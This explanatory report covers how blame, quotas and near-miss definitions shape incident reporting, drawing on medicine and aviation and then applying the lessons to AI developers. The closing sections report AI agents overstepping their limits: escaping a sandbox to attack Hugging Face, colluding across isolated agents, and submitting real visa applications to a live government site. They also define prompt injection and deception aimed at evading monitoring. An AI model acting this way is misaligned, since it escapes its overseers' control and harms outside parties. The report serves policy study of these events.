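# Incident Reporting by AI Developers: How Blame, Quotas and Near-Miss Definitions Shape What Gets Reported

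## What a safety reporting system does

A safety reporting system collects accounts of accidents and close calls from the people who saw them, so that others can prevent similar events. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and chemical works have run such systems for decades, but AI developers are new to them. The European Union and California have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain serious events, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of their close calls.

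An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm, such as a wrong prescription that a pharmacist catches. A hazard is an ongoing condition that could lead to an incident, such as two drugs in look-alike packaging. Under-reporting is the gap between the number of reportable events and the number reported.

Organisations collect near misses because serious accidents are too rare to teach much on their own. Barach and Small, in *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), a review of reporting outside medicine, put near misses at 3 to 300 times the number of harmful events. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a test of a new reporting procedure in hospitals, gives two reasons to collect them: near misses have the same causes as the harm they precede, and witnesses know details that they will soon forget.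 Nobody has fully established that the causes are the same, and Leape and Abookire (2005), in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, written for the World Health Organization (WHO), call this an assumption without proof.

### From event to lesson

Leape and Abookire illustrate each step with a case. Someone in an intensive care unit connects oxygen tubing to a patient's intravenous line, and air enters the bloodstream.

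The hospital can learn from a mistake only if a member of staff notices it. Staff are likely to notice when a patient is injured, but if a nurse had pulled the tube off in time, she might have been the only person who ever knew. AI companies run automated monitors over their systems' inputs and outputs, which helps, but the monitors miss some incidents. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. The study could count only incidents that came to light, so the monitors' real miss rate is probably higher.

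The witness then has to recognise the event as something worth reporting. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a qualitative study, found that hospital staff had a poor understanding of near misses. Clarifying an ambiguous prescription before the patient gets the drug, for example, can look like ordinary work.

Staff must next decide whether to report the problem. Those in the same study nearly always fixed the immediate problem and moved on, which probably wasted time over a year even though it saved time in the moment. The study cites earlier research by Tucker and Edmondson, which found that staff lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that someone could have fixed permanently.

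If a report is filed, someone has to analyse it. In the tubing case, investigators found that the two connectors were similar, that staff had left the oxygen tube disconnected after an earlier treatment, and that the lights were dim.

Finally, a lesson has to reach people who can use it. On its own, the hospital might order staff to label all tubing, which Leape and Abookire consider a weak and cumbersome remedy. An outside body with similar cases from many hospitals can press manufacturers to make connectors that do not fit each other, which makes the mistake physically difficult to make.

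Many health care reporting systems do badly at analysis and feedback, and people who never hear back have less reason to report the next event. According to WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), hospitals receive too many reports to investigate properly, so the stated cause is often just local opinion. *Incident reporting systems* compares two hospital divisions. In one of them, the nurse leaders who analysed reports mostly looked at what the individual had done, and reporters rarely heard back.

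### What a count of reports can tell

The steps up to the filing of a report fit into one line of arithmetic:

reports = events × share noticed × share recognised × share reported

An event reaches the reporting system only if staff notice it, recognise it as reportable and then report it. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 reportable events in a year. If staff notice half of them (500), recognise 40% of those as reportable (200) and report 30% of those (60), the other 940 events go unreported.

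A change in the number of reports means little unless we know which factor changed. Suppose management promises not to punish honest reporters and the last share doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6. The count rises from 60 to 120, although the company is exactly as dangerous as before. The count would also have reached 120 if the number of events had doubled and the shares had stayed the same. If the number of events had halved while the last share doubled, the count would have stayed at 60 and hidden a real improvement.

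The multiplication also limits how much each remedy can achieve. Even if better protection for reporters led this company's employees to report every event they recognised, management would get 200 reports and miss the 800 events that nobody noticed.

Existing systems vary widely in how much they capture. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the United States aviation regulator's reporting systems. This high figure is not surprising, because a bird strike is an obvious, well-defined event for which few people would blame the pilot. In medicine, Barach and Small cite estimates that between 50% and 96% of adverse events go unreported. Both estimates combine the three shares, so they are a poor guide to what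 a designer should fix.

### The reporter's choice

The last share comes out of many individual decisions. A person files a report when

benefit + expected penalty for silence > time it takes + expected cost if someone uses the report against them

An expected amount is a probability multiplied by a size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer measures everything in hours of her own time. Seeing the fault fixed is worth one hour to her, and the form takes half an hour. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the report will damage her standing, which she counts as a loss of 40 hours, so the expected loss is two hours. Nobody penalises silence, so she keeps quiet because reporting would gain her one hour and lose her two and a half.

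A promise of immunity that cuts the 5% to 1% would bring the right-hand side down to 0.9 hours, and she would report. She would also report if silence carried a penalty equivalent to 40 hours, with a 5% chance of discovery, because that would raise the left-hand side to three hours. But a report made under the penalty may be less useful, because she still expects to suffer for what she writes and so has a reason to write as little as she can. Companies face the same temptation. Wei and Heim cite cybersecurity research that found that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep less documentation.

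Most design choices act on one term of this comparison:

- Feedback, thanks and bonuses raise the benefit.
- Legal duties create a penalty for silence, and audits raise the chance that silence comes to light. A report quota, which sets a minimum number of reports per person or team in a period, penalises a low count, whatever the reports contain.
- Short forms cut the time.
- Immunity cuts the expected cost of adverse use, since it is a promise not to penalise the reporter within stated limits. A just culture policy does this for honest mistakes but withholds protection from recklessness and intent. Legal privilege keeps the document out of court. An intermediary receives reports but has no power to punish, as NASA does for United States aviation.

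The definition of a reportable event mostly acts earlier, on the share recognised.

People decide whether to report based on the consequences they fear, which may differ from the real ones. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians expected to report more if the law protected reports from discovery (the procedure by which an opponent in a lawsuit demands documents), though their behaviour might have changed less than they expected. Similarly, a fine for not reporting has little effect on someone who is sure that nobody will find out, and Barach and Small conclude that all reporting is to some extent voluntary.

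The comparison includes only what the reporter gains or loses. Most of the benefit of the tubing report goes to patients in other hospitals, who will never hear of it. A report can therefore be valuable overall even when the reporter would lose more than they gain by filing it.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but does not reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. Barach and Small describe 12 reporting systems outside medicine, of which ten were confidential and two were anonymous.

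Anonymous reports are harder to analyze because nobody can contact the reporter to ask what happened next, and some are unreliable. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee, since in a small team the details of an event may identify its only witness. Wei and Heim note that people still fear exposure even when their anonymity is protected. Barach and Small nevertheless see a use for anonymity when a reporting system is new, until reporters trust the system and have seen results.

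### Three levels of reporting

One event inside an AI company can lead to three separate decisions, and different people make them.

An employee decides whether to tell the employer about an incident. Barach and Small list fear of reprisals, trouble for colleagues and extra work among the personal reasons not to. The company then decides whether to tell other companies, which may use what they learn to compete with it. Wei and Heim add that policymakers still need to settle how antitrust law applies when firms share safety information. The company also decides whether to tell a government, and has to weigh the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity.

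Protections for reporting may cover engineers or their company, but not both. An employer that promises not to discipline honest reporters reduces the risk to its engineers, but it can't control how a regulator or court uses the report. A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a company from specified consequences if it meets conditions such as prompt reporting. This reduces the company's risk, but a manager can still punish the engineer who raised the alarm.

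The decisions also affect one another. Leape and Abookire observe that a report to an outside agency usually begins as a report inside the organisation, so the government will mostly not learn about events that employees keep from their employer. If management at the invented company forwards a quarter of its 60 reports, the agency learns about 15 of the 1,000 events. Outside rules can also discourage reporting inside the organisation. Wei and Heim cite health care research in which people became afraid of being identified in hospitals' internal systems when a government mandate required named reports further up.

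*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting is a comparatively light burden for AI companies, because they report only when an event occurs and the government can scale the paperwork to its severity. This seems right about the time reporting takes, but a developer with rivals and potential plaintiffs will probably worry more about how others use the report.

### Learning against accountability

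How others use a report depends on the system's goal, and Wei and Heim distinguish two. A learning system aims to prevent future harm by getting people to change products and procedures. An accountability system holds someone responsible for past harm, through corrective orders or penalties, and so deters carelessness.

The goal is one of seven dimensions in their framework, which describes how an institution sets up a reporting system. The table lists the options for each dimension and the choices that usually go with each goal, though many real systems depart from this pattern.

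| Dimension | Options | Usual for learning | Usual for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Employees or companies, to a body that cannot punish them | Companies or the public, to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Any | Any |
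| How far the risk went | Hazard; hazard exposed to the outside world; near miss; harm | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Serious harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator for companies; outsiders may stay anonymous |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Information sharing | Audit or regulatory action |

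The two goals conflict because an organisation that expects a penalty for what it discloses will be slow to disclose anything it can hide. Leape and Abookire describe this in systems such as those of American state health departments, which required hospitals to report serious mishaps and could sanction them. Most reports got no response and the agencies seldom shared lessons, so hospitals came to see reporting as "all risk and no gain" and filed relatively few reports. But shielding the reporter may withhold information the public wants, such as which hospital harmed a patient. In surveys that Leape and Abookire cite, 62–73% of Americans thought the law should require health care providers to publish such information.

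Wei and Heim conclude that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and suggest that policymakers who want both may need to build more than one system. They base this on earlier literature and give no count. One of their two sources is the WHO guidelines, in which Leape and Abookire make a weaker claim. Leape and Abookire write that most systems concentrate on one goal, but that a single system can balance both, and that accountability systems should also promote learning. Their examples partly support this. The Netherlands required hospitals to report events that led to death or permanent impairment, and left other reporting voluntary. Denmark used a legal duty to promote learning, requiring health care providers to report adverse events so that others could share and pool the information.

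A reporting system can be mandatory and still support learning. It is much harder to get candid accounts from people if those accounts can be used to punish them. Separating the learning system from the one that imposes penalties avoids this problem only if regulators and courts can't obtain the learning system's files. Otherwise, reporters again have to consider the risk of punishment.

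## How the definition of a near miss changes the reports

Employees consider the risk of punishment only after they have decided that an event is worth reporting. An organisation's definition of a near miss influences that decision and determines how many events are reportable. If a hospital starts counting illegible prescriptions as near misses, it will have many more reportable events, even though nothing on its wards has changed.

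Established industries define near misses in roughly three ways. Some set a measurable threshold, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Some list the types of event that staff must report. Others ask staff to judge whether an event could have caused harm. Most reporting systems combine these approaches.

### Measured triggers

Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for airliners cruising under radar control. If two aircraft break both limits at once, they have lost separation, whether or not anybody on board felt in danger. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that estimates how soon another aircraft will be dangerously close and, if necessary, instructs the pilot to climb or descend. That instruction can also trigger a report.

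The oil and chemical industries use a standard from the American Petroleum Institute, Recommended Practice 754, which sorts failures to keep hazardous materials inside pipes and tanks, and warning signs of such failures, into four tiers. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and Tier 2 the lesser ones. A leak qualifies for one of these tiers if the amount that escapes within an hour passes a threshold for that material, or if it has a listed consequence such as a serious injury. Tier 3 is the closest to a near miss and includes cases where pressure rises past a safe limit or a relief valve opens. Tier 4 tracks weaknesses such as overdue inspections.

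When a near miss is defined by a measured threshold, such as a minimum distance, the designer of a reporting system can control the number of reports by moving the threshold. Reports are consistent because two people looking at the same radar track will agree on the distance, and instruments can often record the event without a witness.

The measured quantity, such as the separation between aircraft, is only a proxy for danger. An airliner climbing quickly to an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft can set off a collision-avoidance instruction even though the pilot was about to level off as planned. A controller forgetting about an aircraft is a worse failure, but no separation trigger will catch it if the aircraft happens to be running late and passes all others at a distance of ten miles. Such triggers also miss any new kind of failure that does not affect the quantity they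 measure.

### Lists of event types

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plant operators to file a licensee event report, usually within 60 days of discovering any event on a set list. The list includes shutdowns required by the plant's operating limits, activations of certain safety systems, and single faults that disable several pieces of equipment meant to back each other up. Many of these events harm nobody, and an operator can tell that one is reportable without judging whether it could have led to an accident.

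Some evidence from hospitals suggests that this helps. *Barriers to incident reporting in a healthcare system* (2002) gave 315 doctors, nurses and midwives in England nine short scenarios about other people's mistakes. In each, a colleague broke a written protocol, followed one, or improvised where none existed. Different versions of each scenario had a good, poor or bad outcome for the patient. Participants were more likely to say they would report the event to a senior member of staff if the colleague had broken a protocol, whatever happened to the patient. A protocol seems to work like a list, since it marks an event as abnormal in advance. But these were stated intentions from volunteers, and some may have wanted to report a protocol violation because there was someone to blame.

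The number of reports depends on how common the listed events are, so a plant with serious problems of an unlisted kind can file few reports. A list can include only failures that someone has seen or thought of. The nuclear rule partly deals with this by adding an open-ended item that requires judgement, covering conditions that could have prevented certain safety systems from working. The United States aviation regulator also allows for judgement in defining near midair collisions. Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other can qualify, but so can any encounter that a pilot reports as a collision hazard.

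### Judgement

In workplace safety, what counts as a near miss is largely a matter of judgement. The usual American definition, which employers attribute to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), covers incidents that caused no injury or damage but easily could have, given "a slight shift in time or position". The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, has similarly open wording that covers occurrences that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation", as quoted in a Georgetown University news story on airline safety.

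The advantage is that people can report a failure that nobody foresaw. Wei and Heim use such a definition for their study, but they don't claim that an organisation could apply it as it stands, and workplace definitions show why. Mississippi State University Extension's *Dawg Tracks Safety Talk* repeats the OSHA definition, which excludes injuries, and then lists minor injuries and unsafe conditions as examples of near misses. The Texas Department of Insurance's version for employers defines a near miss as "a potential hazard or incident". A worker in Texas could reasonably report an unguarded saw that nobody has touched, while someone who reads the OSHA definition literally would wait until a hand slipped.

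Hospitals have the same problem. *The association between attendings' feedback and residents' reporting of near-misses* cites national findings that a clear majority of doctors in training don't report their near misses because they don't know what one is. A nurse interviewed for *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* complained that there were no clear criteria for telling a big mistake from a small one.

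The number of reports then depends partly on who is present. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* used answers from 298 people to build a ten-question scale that measures whether someone tends to see a near miss as a sign of vulnerability or of resilience. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. The number of reports also depends on the employer. A study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, described in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. The number of reported near misses can therefore be a misleading measure of danger, because reports may fall just when the organisation is becoming careless.

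### Caught errors and lucky escapes

In health care, the definition often also depends on whether the error reached the patient. FHA's *Common Formats* describes the standard reporting specifications of the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Under these, an event that did not reach the patient is a near miss, and one that did is an incident, even if it caused no harm. For example, a wrong prescription is a near miss if a pharmacist catches it, but an incident without harm if the patient swallows the drug and nothing happens.

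Psychologists who study near misses use the term in nearly the opposite sense. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, restrict it to good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude last-minute rescues. By their definition, the patient who swallowed the wrong drug had a near miss, but the error the pharmacist caught was not one.

The pharmacist's catch is evidence that at least one check works. When the patient swallows the drug, every check has failed and only luck can prevent harm. If a hospital counts both events under one heading, a rise in the total could mean that staff have become better or worse at catching errors.

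*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* points out that the WHO's international classification does not separate near misses from incidents that carried no risk. Other schemes make finer distinctions. One described in the same paper separates "no harm, impact prevented" from "no harm, impact not prevented", and the index that many American hospitals use for medication errors has four categories for events that cause no harm.

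Even "did not reach the patient" can be interpreted in many ways. *Adaption of a trigger tool to identify harmful incidents*, a study of ambulance care for children, counts incomplete documentation as a near miss because it could pose a risk. It may well pose one, but reporting every incomplete form would leave a service little time for other work.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask reporters for facts and let analysts apply the labels. A framework in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* has separate fields for whether the event reached the patient and whether it was discovered by a person, an alarm, the patient or chance. With those answers, analysts can sort the reports by either definition and re-sort them if the definition changes.

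### Why near misses look like successes

A clear definition helps only if people apply it to events that ended well. This is difficult because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew at the time.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports two sets of experiments. In the first, students and NASA employees and contractors read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. Those who read about the near miss gave ratings similar to those who read about the success, even though chance had played a part in averting failure. Both groups' ratings differed significantly from the ratings given by those who read about the failure.

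In the second set of experiments, participants made daily operating decisions for a simulated vehicle, given estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley's published screenshots show that one group read failure data and a paragraph on earlier near misses, while the comparison group read the same text without that paragraph. Those who read about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

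This could be rational. If a vehicle has survived a dangerous stretch three times, the stretch may be safer than the engineers thought. In an invented case, the chance of failure per trip is either 40% or 10%, and both seem equally likely beforehand, so the average is 25%. The chance of three safe trips is 0.6³, or about 22%, if the true figure is 40%, and 0.9³, or about 73%, if it is 10%. After three safe trips, the probability that the 40% figure is right falls from 50% to 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.73), or about 23%. The average chance of failure falls from 25% to about 17%, so someone would be right to feel a bit safer. But if the engineers already know that the figure is 40%, three safe trips are luck and should not change the estimate.

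Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that it did not fully explain their results. People felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

The experiments measured ratings and choices in a simulation, not whether anyone filed a report. Applying them to reporting requires a fairly small inference, that a person who sees an event as a success has no reason to report it. The English hospital scenarios support this inference. Respondents were generally unlikely to report to a senior colleague, and were most likely to do so when a breach of protocol had harmed the patient. The space shuttle Columbia is the best-known real case. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, all of which had landed, and NASA managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In 2003 a foam strike led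 to the loss of Columbia and its crew.

Tinsley and colleagues, whose scenarios included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, found that whether people become complacent after a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to take precautions. A reporting form might therefore work better if it asks what would have happened had the last check failed, instead of whether the event was serious. A measured trigger avoids the problem at this stage because an instrument can record a loss of separation without anyone feeling alarmed, though managers can still dismiss the event when they read about it.

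### How far staff agree on the same event

Suppose that staff do report an event. Someone then has to classify it, and different people classify the same event differently.

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a Dutch study, reviewers agreed 82–86% of the time on whether a patient's record showed a preventable adverse event, but kappa was only 0.58. If observed agreement was 84%, that kappa implies the reviewers would have agreed about 62% of the time by chance, probably because most records contained no such event. Kappa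 was 0.64 for the type of incident and 0.63 for the severity of harm.

The largest test concerned AHRQ's harm scale. UHC, an alliance of American teaching hospitals, sent invented cases to hospital quality and safety managers, 921 of them in 2011 and 13,280 in 2012, after AHRQ had revised the scale. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports a kappa of 0.51 for the old version and 0.47 for the new one. In three of the nine cases, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same score. Experienced respondents agreed slightly more, with a kappa of 0.58 on the new version. Managers found it hard to tell moderate harm from the levels on either side. *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015) also found relatively poor agreement when nurses rated several scenarios with AHRQ's definitions.

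These managers and nurses were rating harm that had already happened in the scenario. People who classify a near miss by severity must rate harm that did not happen, and they are unlikely to agree more about that.

Better categories can help. *Critical review, development and testing of a taxonomy* describes a scheme built for emergency departments. After minimal training, all four raters chose the same main category in 46 of 59 scenarios (78%). Complete agreement fell to 68% for the subcategories. So broad categories are more reliable, but they give an analyst less detail. Real events are also more confusing than written scenarios, and people often have less information about them, so agreement in practice is probably lower than in the tests that used scenarios.

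This disagreement makes small changes in the totals hard to interpret. If a hospital records 10% fewer severe near misses this year, the cause may be that a new person is doing the scoring. Individual reports are still useful, because an analyst can learn from a good description even if it is filed under the wrong heading.

### Heinrich's ratio

Many organisations collect reports of near misses because of a ratio published in 1931 by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He wrote that for every major injury in industrial accidents there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many conclude that a company can prevent the major injury by reducing the events at the bottom.

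The figure of 300 is still in use. The Texas Department of Insurance tells employers that research indicates about 300 near misses for every serious injury or death. *Achieving and Maintaining Safety in Healthcare Requires Unwavering Institutional and Individual Commitments* applies the same ratio to hospitals. But *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, notes that people call the ratio a "law" when it was only an estimate. The 300 was always the least reliable of the three numbers, because insurance records are a poor source for accidents that hurt nobody and so lead to no claim.

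More than 30 years later, Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed over 1.7 million accident reports and found about 600 near misses per serious injury. Barach and Small's range for other fields is wider still, at 3 to 300. There is no reason to expect a constant ratio, because the number of near misses depends on what counts as one. A company could double its ratio by rewriting its definition.

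The conclusion about prevention is more important than the number, and it fails when minor and major events have different causes. A plant might have 1,000 slips a year, of which one in 1,000 is fatal, and ten gas leaks a year, of which one in ten is fatal, so each hazard causes one expected death a year. If a campaign halves the slips, the total number of events falls by about half, from 1,010 to 510, and the triangle implies that deaths should also fall by half. But expected deaths fall only from 2 to 1.5, because the gas leaks are as dangerous as before.

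Something like this happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had taken its low personal injury rate as a sign that process safety was under control. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, and a site can get very good at preventing these while its pressure vessels deteriorate. The American Petroleum Institute wrote its four-tier standard after investigators of the explosion called for separate indicators of process safety.

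This narrows the case for near-miss reporting but does not defeat it. A near miss is informative about a disaster if the two share a cause, so that the same sequence of failures could have ended in disaster. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline had earlier had a similar near miss and had warned its own pilots, but not other airlines. One report like that is more useful than 300 reports of wet floors. Analysts therefore do better to select reports by how bad the outcome could plausibly have been than to treat the total number of reports as a measure of safety. This again relies on judgements of potential harm, which people make inconsistently, but it is still better than relying on an exact total that doesn't measure safety.

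### What happens when a definition widens

Open-ended definitions bring in more reports of these valuable events, but also more reports of everything else. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* reproduces a passage from the WHO guidelines warning that a request for all errors may produce an overwhelming number of reports.

A hypothetical company's analysts have 400 hours a year, enough to investigate 100 reports at four hours each. Its narrow definition of a near miss brings in 100 reports, of which 40 are true precursors, meaning they share a cause with a possible serious accident. The analysts investigate every report and find all 40.

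The company then widens the definition to anything that "could have caused harm". Reports rise to 600 and true precursors to 90. The analysts still have time for 100 investigations. If they pick reports at random, they will on average find 100 × 90/600 = 15 precursors. The company has more than doubled the number of precursors in its files and understands fewer than half as many as before. Once reports exceed what analysts can handle, random selection yields

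precursors found = investigations possible × share of reports that are precursors

and widening the definition makes things worse whenever it lowers that share.

In practice, analysts would screen the reports rather than choose at random. Suppose an analyst first spends ten minutes reading each report, which takes 100 hours and leaves time for 75 investigations. If the analysts flag 80% of the precursors and 10% of the other reports, they have 72 + 51 = 123 flagged reports to choose from and will find about 44 precursors in 75 investigations. That is slightly better than the 40 they found under the narrow definition. But if they wrongly flag 20% of the other reports, they have 174 to choose from and find only about 31 precursors. Whether the wider definition helps therefore depends almost entirely on how accurately analysts can screen a report in ten minutes.

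The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. Reports that nobody investigates can still be useful, because a computer search might find a pattern in 30 brief accounts of the same faulty valve. But the analysts can give feedback on only a small part of the 600 reports, so people may submit fewer next year. A company that wants the wider definition should probably pay for more analysts first, or fully investigate only the reports that meet a short list of triggers and promise just a quick reading of the rest.

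## Which AI events count as incidents or near misses

Lawmakers have defined reportable AI events narrowly, so the agencies that receive incident reports have mostly avoided large numbers of them. Yet developers have had plenty to report about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts, published by four developers between July and October 2026, of agents doing unauthorised things during training or tests. Few of these events, if any, clearly met a legal definition of an incident. In October, three United States agencies published a much wider definition, which companies can choose whether to use.

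### Definitions that require harm

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, explains that a malfunction or other event involving an AI system qualifies if it brings about, even indirectly, any of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
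- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One of these outcomes must actually have happened, so a near miss never qualifies.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses "critical safety incident" and lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)
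- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A California State Assembly analysis describes such risks as ones that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

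Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. They point out that the first three kinds all require actual harm, often on a scale that would be public knowledge anyway. Only the deception item can cover a near miss, and only when all its conditions are met at once. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it and whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a developer has to file one.

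### The federal definition of a control incident

The three agencies published their definition on 16 October 2026, in a set of voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because of a recent executive order, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting.

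A law-firm summary in the National Law Review gives the two main definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits must define the agent's task or preserve human oversight, and they can be "explicit or implicit". A control near-miss is an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident but did not become one.

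Neither definition mentions harm. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. This changes what counts as a near miss. Suppose an agent is meant to practise on a copy of a government form but tries to open the real one. If a firewall blocks it, the event is a control near-miss. If the agent gets through and files an application that officials throw away, the event is a control incident, although it is still a near miss in the ordinary sense because nobody was harmed. Hospitals also have to choose whether a near miss is only an error that was caught in time or also one that happened to cause no harm.

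Other official bodies use these words differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI events. One OECD entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), describes an event that doesn't count as an "AI Incident" under the monitor's definition because no harm had occurred. The monitor's other label, "hazard", covers events that could plausibly lead to harm as well as lasting conditions. By contrast, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute called one of its own mishaps "a serious incident" when explaining why it had investigated, while stating that the mishap had caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026). A total of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless we know which definition was used.

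### Why prompt injection does not count

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It also excludes actions by a model that someone secretly built to misbehave on a signal. In both cases, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions, although the instructions came from the wrong person.

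They do this to separate control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target, while in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being told to.

The separation is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger because it followed instructions on a web page, the developer needs to make the agent ignore such text. If the agent sends them because doing so helped it finish its task, the developer has to change how it trains or confines the agent. A combined total could hide a rise in the second problem behind a fall in the first. NIST seems likely to keep them apart in its general guidance too. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency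 is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The TechRadar article, whose author is chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that agents harm, because their records are just as exposed no matter who gave the instruction.

A developer often won't know at first whether an attacker was involved, and may struggle to find out by reproducing the event. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, since an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. A developer that suspects prompt injection could therefore leave out an event that later turns out to be a control incident. It would be safer to ask for a report of what the agent did and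 determine the cause afterwards, as hospitals can when their forms ask for facts rather than labels.

### Four cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the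 intrusion to its test. OpenAI then told the public. It also notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed two other cases in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 visa applications in May and August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The company wrote in its own report that such cases had "minimal real-world impact", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

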